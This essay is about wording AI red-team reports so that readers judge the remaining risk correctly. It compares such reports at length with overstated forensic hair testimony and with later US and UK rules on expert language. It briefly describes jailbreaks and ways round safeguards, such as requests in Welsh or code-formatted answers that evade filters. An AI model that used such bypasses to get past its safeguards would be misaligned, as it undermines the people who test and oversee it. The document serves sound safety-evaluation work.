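# Reporting AI red-team findings so that readers judge the remaining risk correctly

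## What red teaming shows and how its results are misread

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The attackers may be people, programs, or both. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developers' cooperation. Developers use the results to repair their systems. Developers, regulators and customers also use them to judge how much danger remains.

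The term "red team" comes from war games. In the game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s. Few AI researchers knew the term when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

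*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the usual procedure for red-teaming systems that generate text, images or other media. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system and invite them to draw out behaviour it should not show. The organisers then analyse the results to reduce that behaviour and to test later models. Participants mostly attack by writing a prompt, reading the response and adjusting the next prompt. The target is often a safeguard, a measure meant to stop the system from producing or doing something harmful, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. A red team may get past a safeguard for a single request, and it may also find a universal bypass, one method that defeats the safeguard across most requests of a prohibited kind.

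Red-teaming exercises differ widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 of them, 38 manual and 190 automated. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Some teams typed into a chat window, while others had programming access to AI agents already in use. Time limits, where set, ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Aims differ too. A company selling a product may look mainly for false or banned content, while a national security body may test whether the AI helps users make chemical or biological weapons.

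People who took no part in red teaming also read its results. Developers commonly publish the results of tests before release in a "system card", a document about how they trained and tested a system. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. These readers can seldom repeat the attacks. Companies withhold details of their testing to protect proprietary data and avoid helping attackers, so readers depend heavily on the report's wording.

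### Proving that a failure exists and measuring how often it occurs

Red teams can prove that a failure exists or measure how often attacks succeed. One confirmed case is enough to prove that a failure exists, however long the search took. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement, where the team reports an attack success rate. This rate is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that a judge counts as successful. An attack goal is what the attacker wants from the system, such as a guide to building a fraudulent website, and an attempt is one try at getting it. The judge may be a person or another AI model.

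Proving that a failure can happen and measuring how often it happens call for different designs. A team that wants to prove a failure should follow its best lead and drop whatever does not work. Its success rate then means little, because it chose the attempts that seemed most likely to work. A team that wants to measure a rate should fix its list of goals and the number of attempts in advance, and should know how often its judge errs. It may then miss a flaw that a patient attacker would have found on the twentieth variation. Readers can misjudge the risk if they confuse the two kinds of result, for instance by treating one striking output as a sign that such outputs are common.

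### Residual risk and calibrated judgment

Most readers want to know the residual risk, which NIST defines as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks commonly require a test of the model's capabilities before safeguards are added, and afterwards either an analysis of residual risk or a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Red-team results often inform that later step.

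Red-team findings can only inform a judgment of the remaining risk, because an attack on a model covers just part of the path to harm. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a hacker who gains access to a powerful language model. How much the hacker benefits depends on their existing skill, how they use the model, and the network they attack. A red team that tests only the model learns nothing about the network.

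A reader who weighs the evidence well makes calibrated judgments, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a regulator estimates, for each of fifty systems, a 10% chance that someone will find a universal bypass within a year. If the regulator is well calibrated, people will find bypasses in about five of the fifty. No single case can show whether the 10% was right. The writer of a red-team report therefore aims to move the reader's estimate by as much as the evidence warrants.

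### Four misreadings

A finding is anything a red team reports, including a null result, which is a search that found no successful attack. Readers can overestimate or underestimate the remaining risk, whether the red team reports a successful attack or a null result.

| Result | Misreading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | Too much risk | "The system gave one prohibited answer, so anyone can now do serious harm with it." |
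| Successful attack | Too little risk | "The developer has blocked that prompt, so the problem is gone." |
| Null result | Too much safety | "The team found no bypass, so there is none." |
| Null result | Too little safety | "A search can never prove a negative, so this one counts for nothing." |

Writers on AI testing complain most that readers take null results as proof of safety. Red teaming yields an indicator of how a model might fail, but, as CSET puts it, "that indicator is often treated as a guarantee". Testers can show that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none. CSET's "often" is an informed impression from a workshop of researchers, officials and company staff, not a finding from a study of how readers behave. The underlying point does not depend on how often the mistake occurs. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low,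 because red teams frequently miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment and notes in the same passage that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

Dismissing a null result altogether is also a mistake, and there is experimental evidence that people make it, though the subjects were mock jurors. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* describes experiments based on a case in which police tested a man accused of firing a gun and found no gunshot residue on him. The researchers varied the detection probability, the chance that the test finds residue if the man did fire. At 50%, the null result should count as some evidence that he did not fire, because about half of people who fired would test clean, compared with nearly all of those who did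 not. Yet in one experiment, according to a Temple Law School summary, jurors gave it little or no weight and responded much as they did when the test could never have found residue. A second experiment, with 420 people from a jury pool, used five detection probabilities from 0% to 100%. Verdicts did not differ among the groups between those extremes. The researchers suspect that jurors use a crude scale, giving a null result no weight at 0%, a great deal at 100%, and about the same moderate weight anywhere between.

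Expert testimony about what the null result could show made no significant difference in the first experiment. Adding a paragraph of explanation to a report may therefore not prevent misreadings, although a safety official with time to study the document may do better than a juror.

Readers who see only a high attack success rate can infer far more danger than the outputs contain when the "harmful" requests were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The study used 160 prompts intended to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, the study reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that compliance would clearly break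 OpenAI's policy for only one of the category's ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

Readers can also underestimate the remaining risk, often because a reported success rate is low. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success each time, an attacker who submits it 392 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, a calculation that Chouldechova and colleagues make for one published attack method. Readers may also underestimate the risk after a repair, since blocking the reported prompt stops that attack but may leave the underlying weakness in place. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix, whereas small code changes often fix flaws in ordinary software. They advise red teams to report an unfixable weakness as a class and each working attack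 as one instance of it.

### Why another team might report something else

Readers are more likely to make any of the four misreadings when they do not know how much the result depended on the team that produced it. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. The make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can each change the outcome considerably, including which risks the exercise covers.

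To isolate the effect of a red team's instructions, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same automated attacker then used each version against five models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Naming the risk very broadly or very precisely worked better than a middle level of detail. A low count of successes is therefore evidence about the instructions as well as the model. The original instructions came from exercises with people, but all the attacks in this experiment were automated, so the size of the effect for human teams is unknown.

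Red teams sometimes don't know whom their results apply to. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) studied practitioners and found that they rarely considered this, because nobody had chosen a target population at the start. The report's writer cannot supply that information at the end of the project.

### The comparison with forensic science

Forensic science has faced a similar problem for much longer. An examiner compares two fingerprints or two hairs and reports to a jury that cannot check the comparison but must decide how much it proves. Some examiners long claimed that their conclusions had to be accurate because the patterns they compared were unique. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences called for measurements of how reliable such analyses are on realistic casework, as *After Uniqueness* recounts. Since then, audits such as the FBI's review of its own hair testimony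 have documented that examiners overstated their conclusions, and reformers have promoted tools such as the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one statement over a competing one.

Forensic scientists have also thought harder than most about null results. In their commentary *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, Thompson and Scurich object that people often dismiss such results by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'*, distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that nobody made. They discuss a man accused of attacking a woman who spat on him. Finding none of her DNA on his T-shirt supports his denial, unless he changed T-shirts straight after the alleged attack, in which case the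 result supports neither side. A red team can likewise search where the flaw could not have appeared, for instance by testing a model without the tools it will have in use.

The comparison has limits that affect what a red team can borrow. A forensic examiner usually helps to settle one disputed past event, and the trace on the T-shirt does not change in response to the examination. Attackers adapt and, as Sinha and colleagues stress, target the weakest link, whether it is in the AI model or in the ordinary software around it. The system also changes when the developer updates the model or its safeguards, so a red-team result describes the system at one time and under particular conditions. Majumdar and colleagues add that users' behaviour and the threats keep changing after release, and that no amount of testing beforehand can anticipate every problem.

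Above all, residual risk concerns future attacks, many of them by people nobody has identified, using methods that may not exist yet. An error rate measured on old fingerprints may hold reasonably well for the next fingerprint of similar quality, but a red team's record against last year's flaws is weaker evidence about next year's. Red teams can learn from forensic science how to state the strength of a result without overstating it, but it helps them much less in predicting future attacks from that result.

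### An invented engagement

The worked examples from here on use an invented developer, red team and numbers. The developer has put safeguards on an AI system. The red team has attacked the system and has four results to report.

- **(a)** The team pursued 400 attack goals and made one attempt at each. An automated judge flagged 12 of the attempts as successes. This judge catches 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures.
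- **(b)** The team made 3,000 attempts in the most severe category of harm. An expert reviewed every flagged output and confirmed none as a success.
- **(c)** Experts spent 200 hours in total looking for a universal bypass and found none.
- **(d)** In an earlier trial, the same team searched for 10 planted flaws and found 7.

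## How forensic experts overstated evidence and what was changed

Police laboratories in the United States long linked suspects to crimes by comparing hairs under a microscope. An examiner compared more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene with those of around 50 hairs from the suspect, and called the hairs "consistent" if the features agreed. Nobody knew how many other people's hairs would also have agreed, so the examiner could properly say only that the suspect was one of an unknown number of people who might have left the hair. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) recount in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that by 1985 even senior FBI staff accepted that hair could not identify one person. But FBI examiners went on implying that it could.

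Garrett's *Bad Hair* (2016) begins with Santae Tribble, a 17-year-old who stood trial for murder in Washington, D.C., in 1980. An FBI examiner testified about hairs from a stocking mask that the killer had thrown away. He said that they "matched in all microscopic characteristics" with Tribble's, and that he had seen two people's hairs match this way only on "very rare occasions". The prosecutor then told the jury that there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. The rest of the prosecution's case relied mainly on a police informant, and several witnesses placed Tribble at his mother's home in Maryland. He served 23 years. In 2012, DNA tests showed that the 13 hairs came from a dog and three people other than Tribble.

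The claim became stronger each time someone restated it. The examiner had observed that some features agreed. He added that such agreement was rare, though he had no data to show this, and the prosecutor replaced "rare" with a number.

### The FBI's review of its own testimony

The exonerations of Tribble and two other men prompted the FBI and the Justice Department to re-examine old hair cases. In July 2012 they agreed to do so with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The four organisations first wrote down which conclusions hair comparison could support and defined three kinds of statement that went further. FBI scientists and lawyers tried the definitions on 12 transcripts, then wrote instructions for the reviewers.

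By 2015 the FBI had traced about 21,700 cases involving hair comparison. The reviewers kept those in which the hair evidence implicated a defendant who was convicted, nobody had analysed DNA, and the examiner had compared the hair before 2000. That left about 3,000 cases, of which they had reviewed about 500. A transcript counted as erroneous if it contained at least one overstatement, even if the examiner gave a caveat elsewhere in the testimony.

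The partners announced the first results in April 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors*. Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials (96%) where their testimony counted against the defendant. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or in written reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of these defendants had already been executed. An update in 2018 covered 484 transcripts and found more than 2,000 errors across 450 of them (93%).

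These percentages measure overstatement, not how often examiners linked a hair to the wrong person. An examiner could exaggerate the strength of a correct match or describe a wrong one modestly. Cole and colleagues note that a 96% rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any rate of false matches from 0% to 100%.

The legal scholar David Kaye objects that the reviewers also counted too many statements as errors. They accepted testimony that a hair was consistent with the defendant's hair sample, but not that it was consistent with having come from the defendant. Kaye regards both statements as scientifically acceptable, though jurors may misunderstand them, and thinks that such phrases should not be counted as scientific errors. The partners in the review sometimes disagreed. In Joseph Sledge's case, the FBI first classified the testimony as appropriate, but the Innocence Project and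 the defence lawyers persuaded the Justice Department that it was not.

Outsiders cannot tell how much such choices affected the total, because the FBI has never published the transcripts, the names of the cases or the number of errors of each type. A stricter definition of error would lower the 93%, but it would probably not overturn the main finding, since the FBI was judging its own staff and the average erroneous transcript contained several errors.

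### Three ways of overstating a result

Some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. At the 1980 trial of John Jerome White for sexual assault in Georgia, a state expert said that hairs from a bedsheet were "similar enough" to White's "to say they have the same origin". Comparing hairs under a microscope could not support this conclusion, because other people's hairs might have looked just as similar.

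A red-team report would make the same error as the expert in White's case if it said, "Our experts found no universal bypass in 200 hours, so the safeguard has none." This leaves out the other explanation, which is that the team missed a bypass. That is a real possibility, because the invented team missed three of the ten planted flaws in its earlier trial.

In three cases that ended in exoneration, Arnold Melnikoff, who directed Montana's state crime laboratory, testified to probabilities he had no data for. He said there was one chance in 100 that a head hair came from someone other than the defendant, gave the same figure for a pubic hair, and multiplied the two to get one in 10,000. Even if both figures had been sound, he could not simply have multiplied them, because the features of a person's head hair and pubic hair are related.

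Some experts took their number, one in 40,000, from research that the Canadian hair examiner Barry Gaudette published in the 1970s. The US presidential science council PCAST and others have criticised his methods. The figure was the share of hairs from different people that Gaudette could not tell apart in his study, but experts presented it as the chance that someone other than the defendant had left the hair. That chance also depends on how many other people could have left it and on the rest of the evidence.

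An examiner could make the same mistake in words. The reviewers classed "a very remote possibility" as an error of this kind, because an examiner who uses the phrase is also telling jurors how rare a coincidence would be.

A red team would repeat Melnikoff's calculation if it wrote that the model complies with 1 attack in 100 and the output filter misses 1 harmful answer in 100, so only 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. The multiplication is valid only if the filter misses harmful answers equally often whichever attack produced them. An attacker who asks for the answer in code may get past both the model and the filter, so the true rate could be close to 1 in 100 even if the team measured both figures correctly. A report makes the same error in words if it calls a universal bypass "very unlikely" after a failed search without giving grounds for the estimate.

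**Citing experience as proof of accuracy.** At a 1990 kidnapping trial, the FBI examiner Michael Malone said that in 10,000 comparisons he had only twice been unable to tell apart hairs from two different people. Jurors could easily have heard this as an error rate of 2 in 10,000. But Malone did not know the true source of the hairs in his casework, so when two hairs looked alike, he could not tell whether they came from one person or from two people with similar hair. His count was therefore reliable only if his matches were already accurate, which is what it was supposed to prove. Wisconsin Watch points out that even billions of comparisons would not show how many people have hair that looks identical.

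A red team would be making the equivalent claim if it wrote, "In eight years of testing, our experts have missed a universal bypass only twice." The team learns of a miss only if somebody else finds the bypass and reports it, so the count leaves out any that nobody has found or that an attacker has kept secret. A trial with even ten planted flaws is much better evidence, because the organisers know what was there to find.

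Cole and colleagues could sort 82 cases of erroneous testimony, drawn from several datasets, by main error. Experts gave an unfounded probability in 42 cases, attributed the evidence to a single source in 27 and relied on their experience in 13. The FBI has released no such breakdown, but unfounded probabilities are also the most common error in its data. One reason may be that jurors wanted to know how often hair from different people would appear to match. Two former heads of the FBI's hair unit said that nobody had properly trained them to answer this question, and there was no scientific way to know. Similarly, when a red team finds no bypass, the reader of its report is likely to ask how probable it is that one exists anyway. If the team has not prepared an answer, it will be tempted to improvise one.

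### Careful wording in wrongful convictions

The FBI's review left out state and local laboratories, although the FBI had trained hundreds of their examiners. To cover them, Cole and colleagues used the National Registry of Exonerations, which records people who were convicted and later cleared on new evidence of innocence. They found 125 cases since 1989 in which hair comparison had contributed to a false conviction. These people spent a total of 1,918 years in prison. The researchers then applied the FBI review's definitions, as well as they could reconstruct them, to the 118 cases in which an expert's comparison or racial classification of a hair had pointed to the defendant. They compared the results with the FBI's figures and an audit by the Texas Forensic Science Commission.

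| Evidence | Erroneous | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FBI testimony, 2018 update | 450 of 484 transcripts | 93% |
| FBI written reports, 2018 update | 856 of 1,729 reports | 50% |
| FBI experts in exoneration cases | 16 of 19 cases | 84% |
| State and local experts in exoneration cases | 39 of 99 cases | 39% |
| State and local experts in the Texas audit | 25 of 58 cases | 43% |

Errors were 86% more common in the FBI's testimony (93%) than in its written reports (50%). Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that experts wanted to help win the trial. The comparison can't establish this, because the reviewers mostly used written reports where they had no transcript, so the two figures come largely from different cases. Many of the reports probably come from cases that ended in guilty pleas. Testimony is also longer than a report, which leaves more room for mistakes, and the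 reports followed templates.

In one case the researchers could directly compare an examiner's written report with his testimony. Myron Scholberg of the FBI wrote that a hair was microscopically like the victim's and could have come from her. At the trial of Emerson Stevens he said the same, but added that the hair had "a unique pattern".

Questioning could push an expert even further. At the 1989 murder trial of Drew Whitley in Pennsylvania, the expert first said that the hair fragments were too small for her to call them consistent with Whitley's. The defence lawyer and then the trial judge pressed her to say whether they were consistent or not. She eventually said yes, withdrew it, and finally said she believed the hairs "would have come from one individual". She may only have meant that the fragments all came from the same head. A red team faces similar pressure when executives ask for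 a yes or no in a briefing, so its spoken account may be less careful than its written report.

Experts outside the FBI overstated evidence less often. Cole and colleagues found overstatement in 39% of 99 state and local cases. They had full transcripts for only 28 of these and could have missed errors in the rest, but the rate in those 28 was lower, at 32%. Texas officials, who had transcripts for all their cases, found a rate of 43%. In the 15 cases where the researchers could confirm that the FBI had trained the expert, the rate was 80%. The FBI's habits may therefore have spread further than the average suggests, though 15 cases is a small sample.

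In 60 of the 99 state and local cases, courts convicted innocent people after expert testimony that was appropriate under the FBI's standard. Across all 118 cases, the experts' most common descriptions were "same" or "similar" (62 cases) and "consistent with" (47 cases). At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial in Wisconsin, a state expert called a hair from his shirt "similar" to the victim's and "consistent" with it. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could say only that a common source was "not impossible". The jury convicted Avery, and DNA tests later showed that he was not the rapist.

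The standard itself also allowed phrases that most listeners would take as strong evidence. One expert in Oklahoma testified that the hairs came from the defendant or that there "could be another individual somewhere in the world" with the same characteristics. This testimony was judged appropriate because it admitted another possible source, though the wording hardly suggests that such people might number in the millions.

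Some prosecutors overstated findings that experts had reported cautiously. An FBI report described a hair as similar to both the victim's and that of Kevin Martin, a suspect in a killing in Washington. The prosecutor told Martin's lawyer and the trial judge that the FBI's technician was prepared to say the hair was Martin's, and Martin did not contest the charge. A developer's marketing staff can overstate a red-team report in the same way by changing "we found no bypass" to "experts confirmed that the system is secure".

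### What a sample of exonerations cannot show

Cole and colleagues suggest that the wording may have mattered little, and that jurors may have responded mainly to the presence of forensic evidence. Their sample cannot show this because everyone in it was convicted. It leaves out the innocent defendants whom juries acquitted, perhaps because an expert spoke carefully.

In an invented example, experts testify against 1,000 innocent defendants, carefully in 800 trials and with overstatements in 200. Juries convict 10% of the defendants after careful testimony (80 people) and 25% after overstatement (50 people). Overstatement therefore makes a wrongful conviction two and a half times as likely, but a researcher who sees only the 130 wrongful convictions will find careful testimony in 62% of them, about the same as the 61% in the Registry's state and local cases.

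Now suppose that experts speak carefully in 610 trials and overstate in 390, and that juries convict 10% either way. The researcher finds careful testimony in 61% of the wrongful convictions, and this time the wording made no difference. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing how often juries acquitted after each kind of testimony. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that no such data exist. The Texas audit does not provide them, because it too covers only convictions.

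The researchers have other grounds for their suspicion. FBI experts, who overstated the most, testified in only 15% of the exoneration cases involving hair, although by one estimate they handled 20% to 50% of hair work nationwide. But that estimate is rough, and FBI cases may have differed in how strong the other evidence was or how easily a convicted person could later prove innocence. An experiment with mock jurors also found that "match" testimony was no more damaging than a more modest phrase.

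The other evidence in these cases makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the hair testimony. Witnesses had often identified the defendant, and sometimes there was a confession. The hair comparison was the only evidence connecting the defendant with the scene in just 10 of the 125 cases. The Registry study does establish that approved wording failed to protect many innocent people.

A study of red-team reports only for AI systems that later caused harm would have the same problem. If most of those reports used cautious language, we would learn little about whether caution helped. The researcher would also need reports on systems that caused no harm and a record of what readers of the reports decided.

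### Errors other than a wrong match

An expert's choice of words is one of several ways forensic evidence can go wrong. *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (National Institute of Justice, 2023) describes John Morgan's review of 732 cases that the Registry had linked to such evidence. The cases involved 1,391 forensic examinations in 34 disciplines, and Morgan found an error connected with the forensic evidence in 891 of the examinations. Most of these errors were not misidentifications or misclassifications by a forensic scientist.

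Morgan sorted the errors into five groups: misstatements in laboratory reports, wrong identifications or classifications, misleading testimony, errors by lawyers or courts, and failures to collect, examine or report evidence. Of the 143 hair comparisons in his data, 59% involved at least one of these errors, but only 20% involved a wrong identification or classification. The figures for fingerprints were 46% and 18%. By contrast, all 130 drug examinations involved a misclassification, and in 129 of them the mistake came from a testing kit used in the field.

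Morgan started from wrongful convictions, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary forensic work. They are more useful as a guide to where to look for problems. A red-team report can mislead even if the judge classified every output correctly, for example if a manager deletes an inconvenient result.

Morgan also found that most errors in hair testimony conformed to the standards recognised at the time of the trial. The FBI's reviewers had measured old testimony against limits that the four organisations set in 2012. This shifts some of the blame from individual examiners to their profession, though the testimony was still flawed. A red team can likewise follow its employer's reporting template exactly and still overstate its results.

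Bullet-lead analysis shows how a sound measurement can support an unsound conclusion. From the early 1980s to 2004, the FBI performed about 2,500 analyses comparing the chemical composition of bullets from crime scenes with that of suspects' bullets. The reasoning was that each batch of lead had its own composition, so bullets with the same composition shared an origin. In 2004, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the FBI measured the composition correctly, had chosen acceptable elements to measure and was using the best available method. The committee's main concern was how prosecutors and jurors would interpret the result. A match between two bullets did not show how many others had the same composition, or that the two came from the suspect's box.

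The FBI stopped offering bullet lead analysis. By then, Jimmy Ates had already been convicted of murder, largely on the basis of this analysis. He left a Florida prison in 2008, after ten years, when a court overturned his conviction.

Result (b) of the invented engagement could mislead in the same way. Suppose the expert made no mistakes and none of the 3,000 attempts in the most severe category succeeded. The count would be accurate, but a report's conclusion that "attackers cannot obtain this material" would depend on future attackers using methods like the team's.

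### The new rules for testimony

The broad push for reform began with a 2009 report by the National Academy of Sciences. The report found "serious deficiencies" in the country's forensic science and called hair comparison "highly unreliable". In 2013 the government set up a National Commission on Forensic Science, with about 30 scientists, lawyers and police professionals. Attorney General Jeff Sessions closed the commission in April 2017, and the Justice Department continued the reforms through its own working group.

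After the hair review, the FBI commissioned a root cause analysis, an inquiry into why an error occurred and why nobody stopped it. The consultants, ABS Group, published it in 2018 and mainly blamed weak leadership and overconfident laboratory managers. Examiners had too much freedom over what they said in court, kept few records and saw themselves more as detectives than as impartial scientists. The laboratory had no explicit criteria for when a statement went beyond the science.

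The FBI had missed several chances to write formal guidance on how examiners should word their conclusions. At a symposium it hosted in 1985, a committee proposed wording for reports, but the FBI adopted no formal guidance afterwards. Some of the proposed wording would count as an overstatement today. In 1991, after a complaint that an examiner had used the term "perfect match", managers advised against it. In 1995, another examiner tried to say "match" at the trial of O. J. Simpson. The judge forbade the word, and the head of the hair unit told examiners to stop using it. Managers were banning individual phrases, but examiners could still convey the same certainty in other words.

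The Justice Department then wrote rules for whole disciplines. Its *Approval of Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* (January 2018) introduced standard wording for fingerprint evidence and a system for monitoring testimony. Similar rules now cover more than a dozen disciplines, including hair. They bind only the department's own examiners, though state and local laboratories often follow its lead. The department's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Hair Discipline* (2020) requires laboratories to attach the rules to their reports or refer to them there, so readers can look up what a term means.

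For some disciplines, the rules give examiners a short list of permitted conclusions. A firearms examiner can report that two marks have the same source, that they have different sources, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The rules also forbid examiners from claiming a "zero error rate" or saying they are "100% certain". The 2020 fingerprint rules, summarised by Duke Law (2020), add that examiners may not use the word "individualize", base a conclusion on the "uniqueness" of a print, or say that two prints share a source "to the exclusion of all other sources".

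An evaluating official checks that experts follow the rules by watching the testimony or reviewing a recording or transcript. The Department of Justice's current *Testimony Monitoring Framework* (2024), in force since February 2025, requires the expert to have followed the laboratory's procedures, qualified each statement properly, stayed within the limits of the method, and used the approved language. The official should normally finish within 30 days and record the evaluation in writing. The laboratory then goes through the results with the expert.

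Before concluding that an expert's testimony contained a serious failure, the official asks the lawyer who called the expert whether a court ruling or something else outside the expert's control explains it. Every laboratory must have a written procedure for dealing with such failures. These measures address testimony that is looser than the expert's careful written report, which a review of reports alone would miss.

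### Whether the changes worked

There is little evidence that the rules have made testimony more accurate. In 2015 an FBI official said the Bureau's examiners no longer made the kinds of statements the hair review identified, but gave no figures. Monitoring could provide figures, because officials record whether each expert complied, but the framework lets each laboratory choose its own criteria for compliance. A 95% pass rate might therefore mean different things at different laboratories, and it would not show how jurors understood the testimony.

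In 2015 the FBI urged states to carry out their own audits. Cole and colleagues knew of no more than 17 states that had begun them, and none had published its results by 2023. Morgan judged that better technology, testimony standards or practice standards might have prevented about half of the wrongful convictions he studied. He was judging standards in general, in hindsight, and did not test the Department's rules.

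Lawyers can also cite a limit on testimony to justify anything that falls within it. In *U.S. v. Green* (2024), the defence asked the court to restrict a firearms expert's testimony. Prosecutors replied that the expert should be free to testify up to the limits in the Department's rules. A company that publishes its own rules for safety claims may likewise defend a doubtful claim by saying its rules allow it.

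Some firearms specialists fear that an expert who accepts weaker wording in one case will lose credibility in the next. When one author made this argument, the Texas Forensic Science Commission replied that it knew of no evidence to support the claim and that courts commonly limit testimony.

Rules for experts may do little for readers who do not know the rules. Clarke, a writer for *Criminal Legal News*, reports that jurors have trouble telling good forensic testimony from bad, and describes a short training video that uses the Department's rules to teach them how. OSAC, a body under NIST that promotes forensic standards, requires such standards to specify the language of reports and testimony, and says that police, lawyers, judges and jurors need to understand it. A laboratory can specify its language by writing a list, but it has to test the list on people to make sure they understand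 it.

Simon Cole, the Registry study's lead author, had already criticized the substance of the rules in *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making* (2018). He objects to sorting all evidence into a few categories, because two comparisons of almost equal strength can fall on either side of a boundary, and the jury then hears "same source" about one and "inconclusive" about the other. He would have experts report the strength of the evidence on a continuous scale. He also objects that the permitted conclusions still express certainty, which no comparison can provide.

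He calls many of the barred statements "false concessions" because experts may still say something logically equivalent. The Department of Justice's *Firearms and Toolmarks* (2023) still allows an examiner to conclude that two marks come from the same source, which rules out every other source even if the examiner doesn't say so. The Department reviewed its rules again after the federal rule on expert testimony changed in 2023 and decided that they needed no revision.

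Cole's objection rests on logic rather than data about jurors, so it applies equally to a red-team template that forbids "the system is safe" but allows "the safeguard withstands all known and unknown attacks".

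## Deciding what kind of claim a finding supports

The writer should first decide what kind of claim the results justify, because an observation, a guess about its cause and a judgment of its strength as evidence each need different support. This decision is still necessary even if a template bans the phrase "the system is safe".

The Forensic Science Regulator, which sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales, guides forensic experts there through this decision in *Forensic science activities* (2026). A group of practitioners and academics drafted the guidance because forensic experts had long interpreted and communicated results inconsistently.

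### Five kinds of statement

The guidance separates factual statements from four kinds of interpretation. In the table, a proposition is one of two or more competing statements against which an expert weighs evidence. The red-team examples are invented.

| Kind | What the writer may state | Red-team example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What the team did and observed | "We sent this prompt to version 2 and received this answer." |
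| Analytical | What something is, or how much of it there is, allowing for measurement error | "The program that the system wrote is working malware: it copied passwords from our test computer." |
| Investigative | Possible explanations for a result | "The filter may have missed this request because we wrote it in Welsh." |
| Evaluative | How much more probable a result is under one proposition than under another | "A failed search is more probable if no bypass exists than if one does." |
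| Categorical | That something is or is not so, because no plausible alternative remains | "The filter does not block every request for malware, because it let this one through." |

The Regulator illustrates factual statements with a search for some material. "I found none of the material" is one, but a claim that the material was absent may go beyond the facts. An examiner knows directly what she examined, how she did it and what she saw. To say that the material was absent, she must also assume that her method would have detected it. If the method needs 100 particles to react, for example, a sleeve with 50 particles on it will look clean.

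The Regulator's model sentence therefore names the item, the material and the method. A red team can likewise name the version of the system, the kind of flaw it looked for, its methods and the time it spent.

However, the Regulator advises experts not to issue a purely factual report if the reader must draw an inference to understand or use it. An official who reads "we searched for 200 hours and found no bypass" must infer how likely the team was to find a bypass if one existed, which takes specialist knowledge. The team should either supply that evaluation or say plainly that it has not made one.

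Analytical statements cover questions that a measurement can settle, such as whether a powder is cocaine. The examiner must allow for error, so she can report that a driver was over the alcohol limit only if the whole uncertainty range is above it. A red team can apply the same rule when it tests a system against a maximum attack success rate.

Investigative opinions are possible explanations for a result. They help detectives decide where to look next, but they do not establish how strongly the result supports any explanation, and the Regulator tells experts to make this clear. The true explanation may not be on the list. Knowing that an explanation is possible is also not enough to judge how probable the result would be if that explanation were true.

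Red teams offer many opinions about why a safeguard failed, because engineers want to know. A suitable warning would be: "These are possible explanations for further testing. We have not assessed the evidence for any of them, and there may be others." Without this warning, a guess about Welsh, for example, could end up in a risk assessment as a known weakness.

To form an evaluative opinion, an expert compares how probable the result would be under at least two mutually exclusive propositions, and usually expresses the comparison as a likelihood ratio. The expert does not say which proposition is more likely to be true, because that also depends on the other evidence.

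Champod and colleagues (2016) show why the second proposition matters. If an expert reports that glass on a man's clothes is "consistent with" a broken window, the report covers only one version of events. It is more balanced to say that the glass is more likely to be found if he broke the window than if he had nothing to do with it. The Regulator also advises against "consistent with" when only the prosecution has given its account. In a red-team report, "the results are consistent with a strong safeguard" has the same fault, because the results may be equally consistent with a weak safeguard and a poor search.

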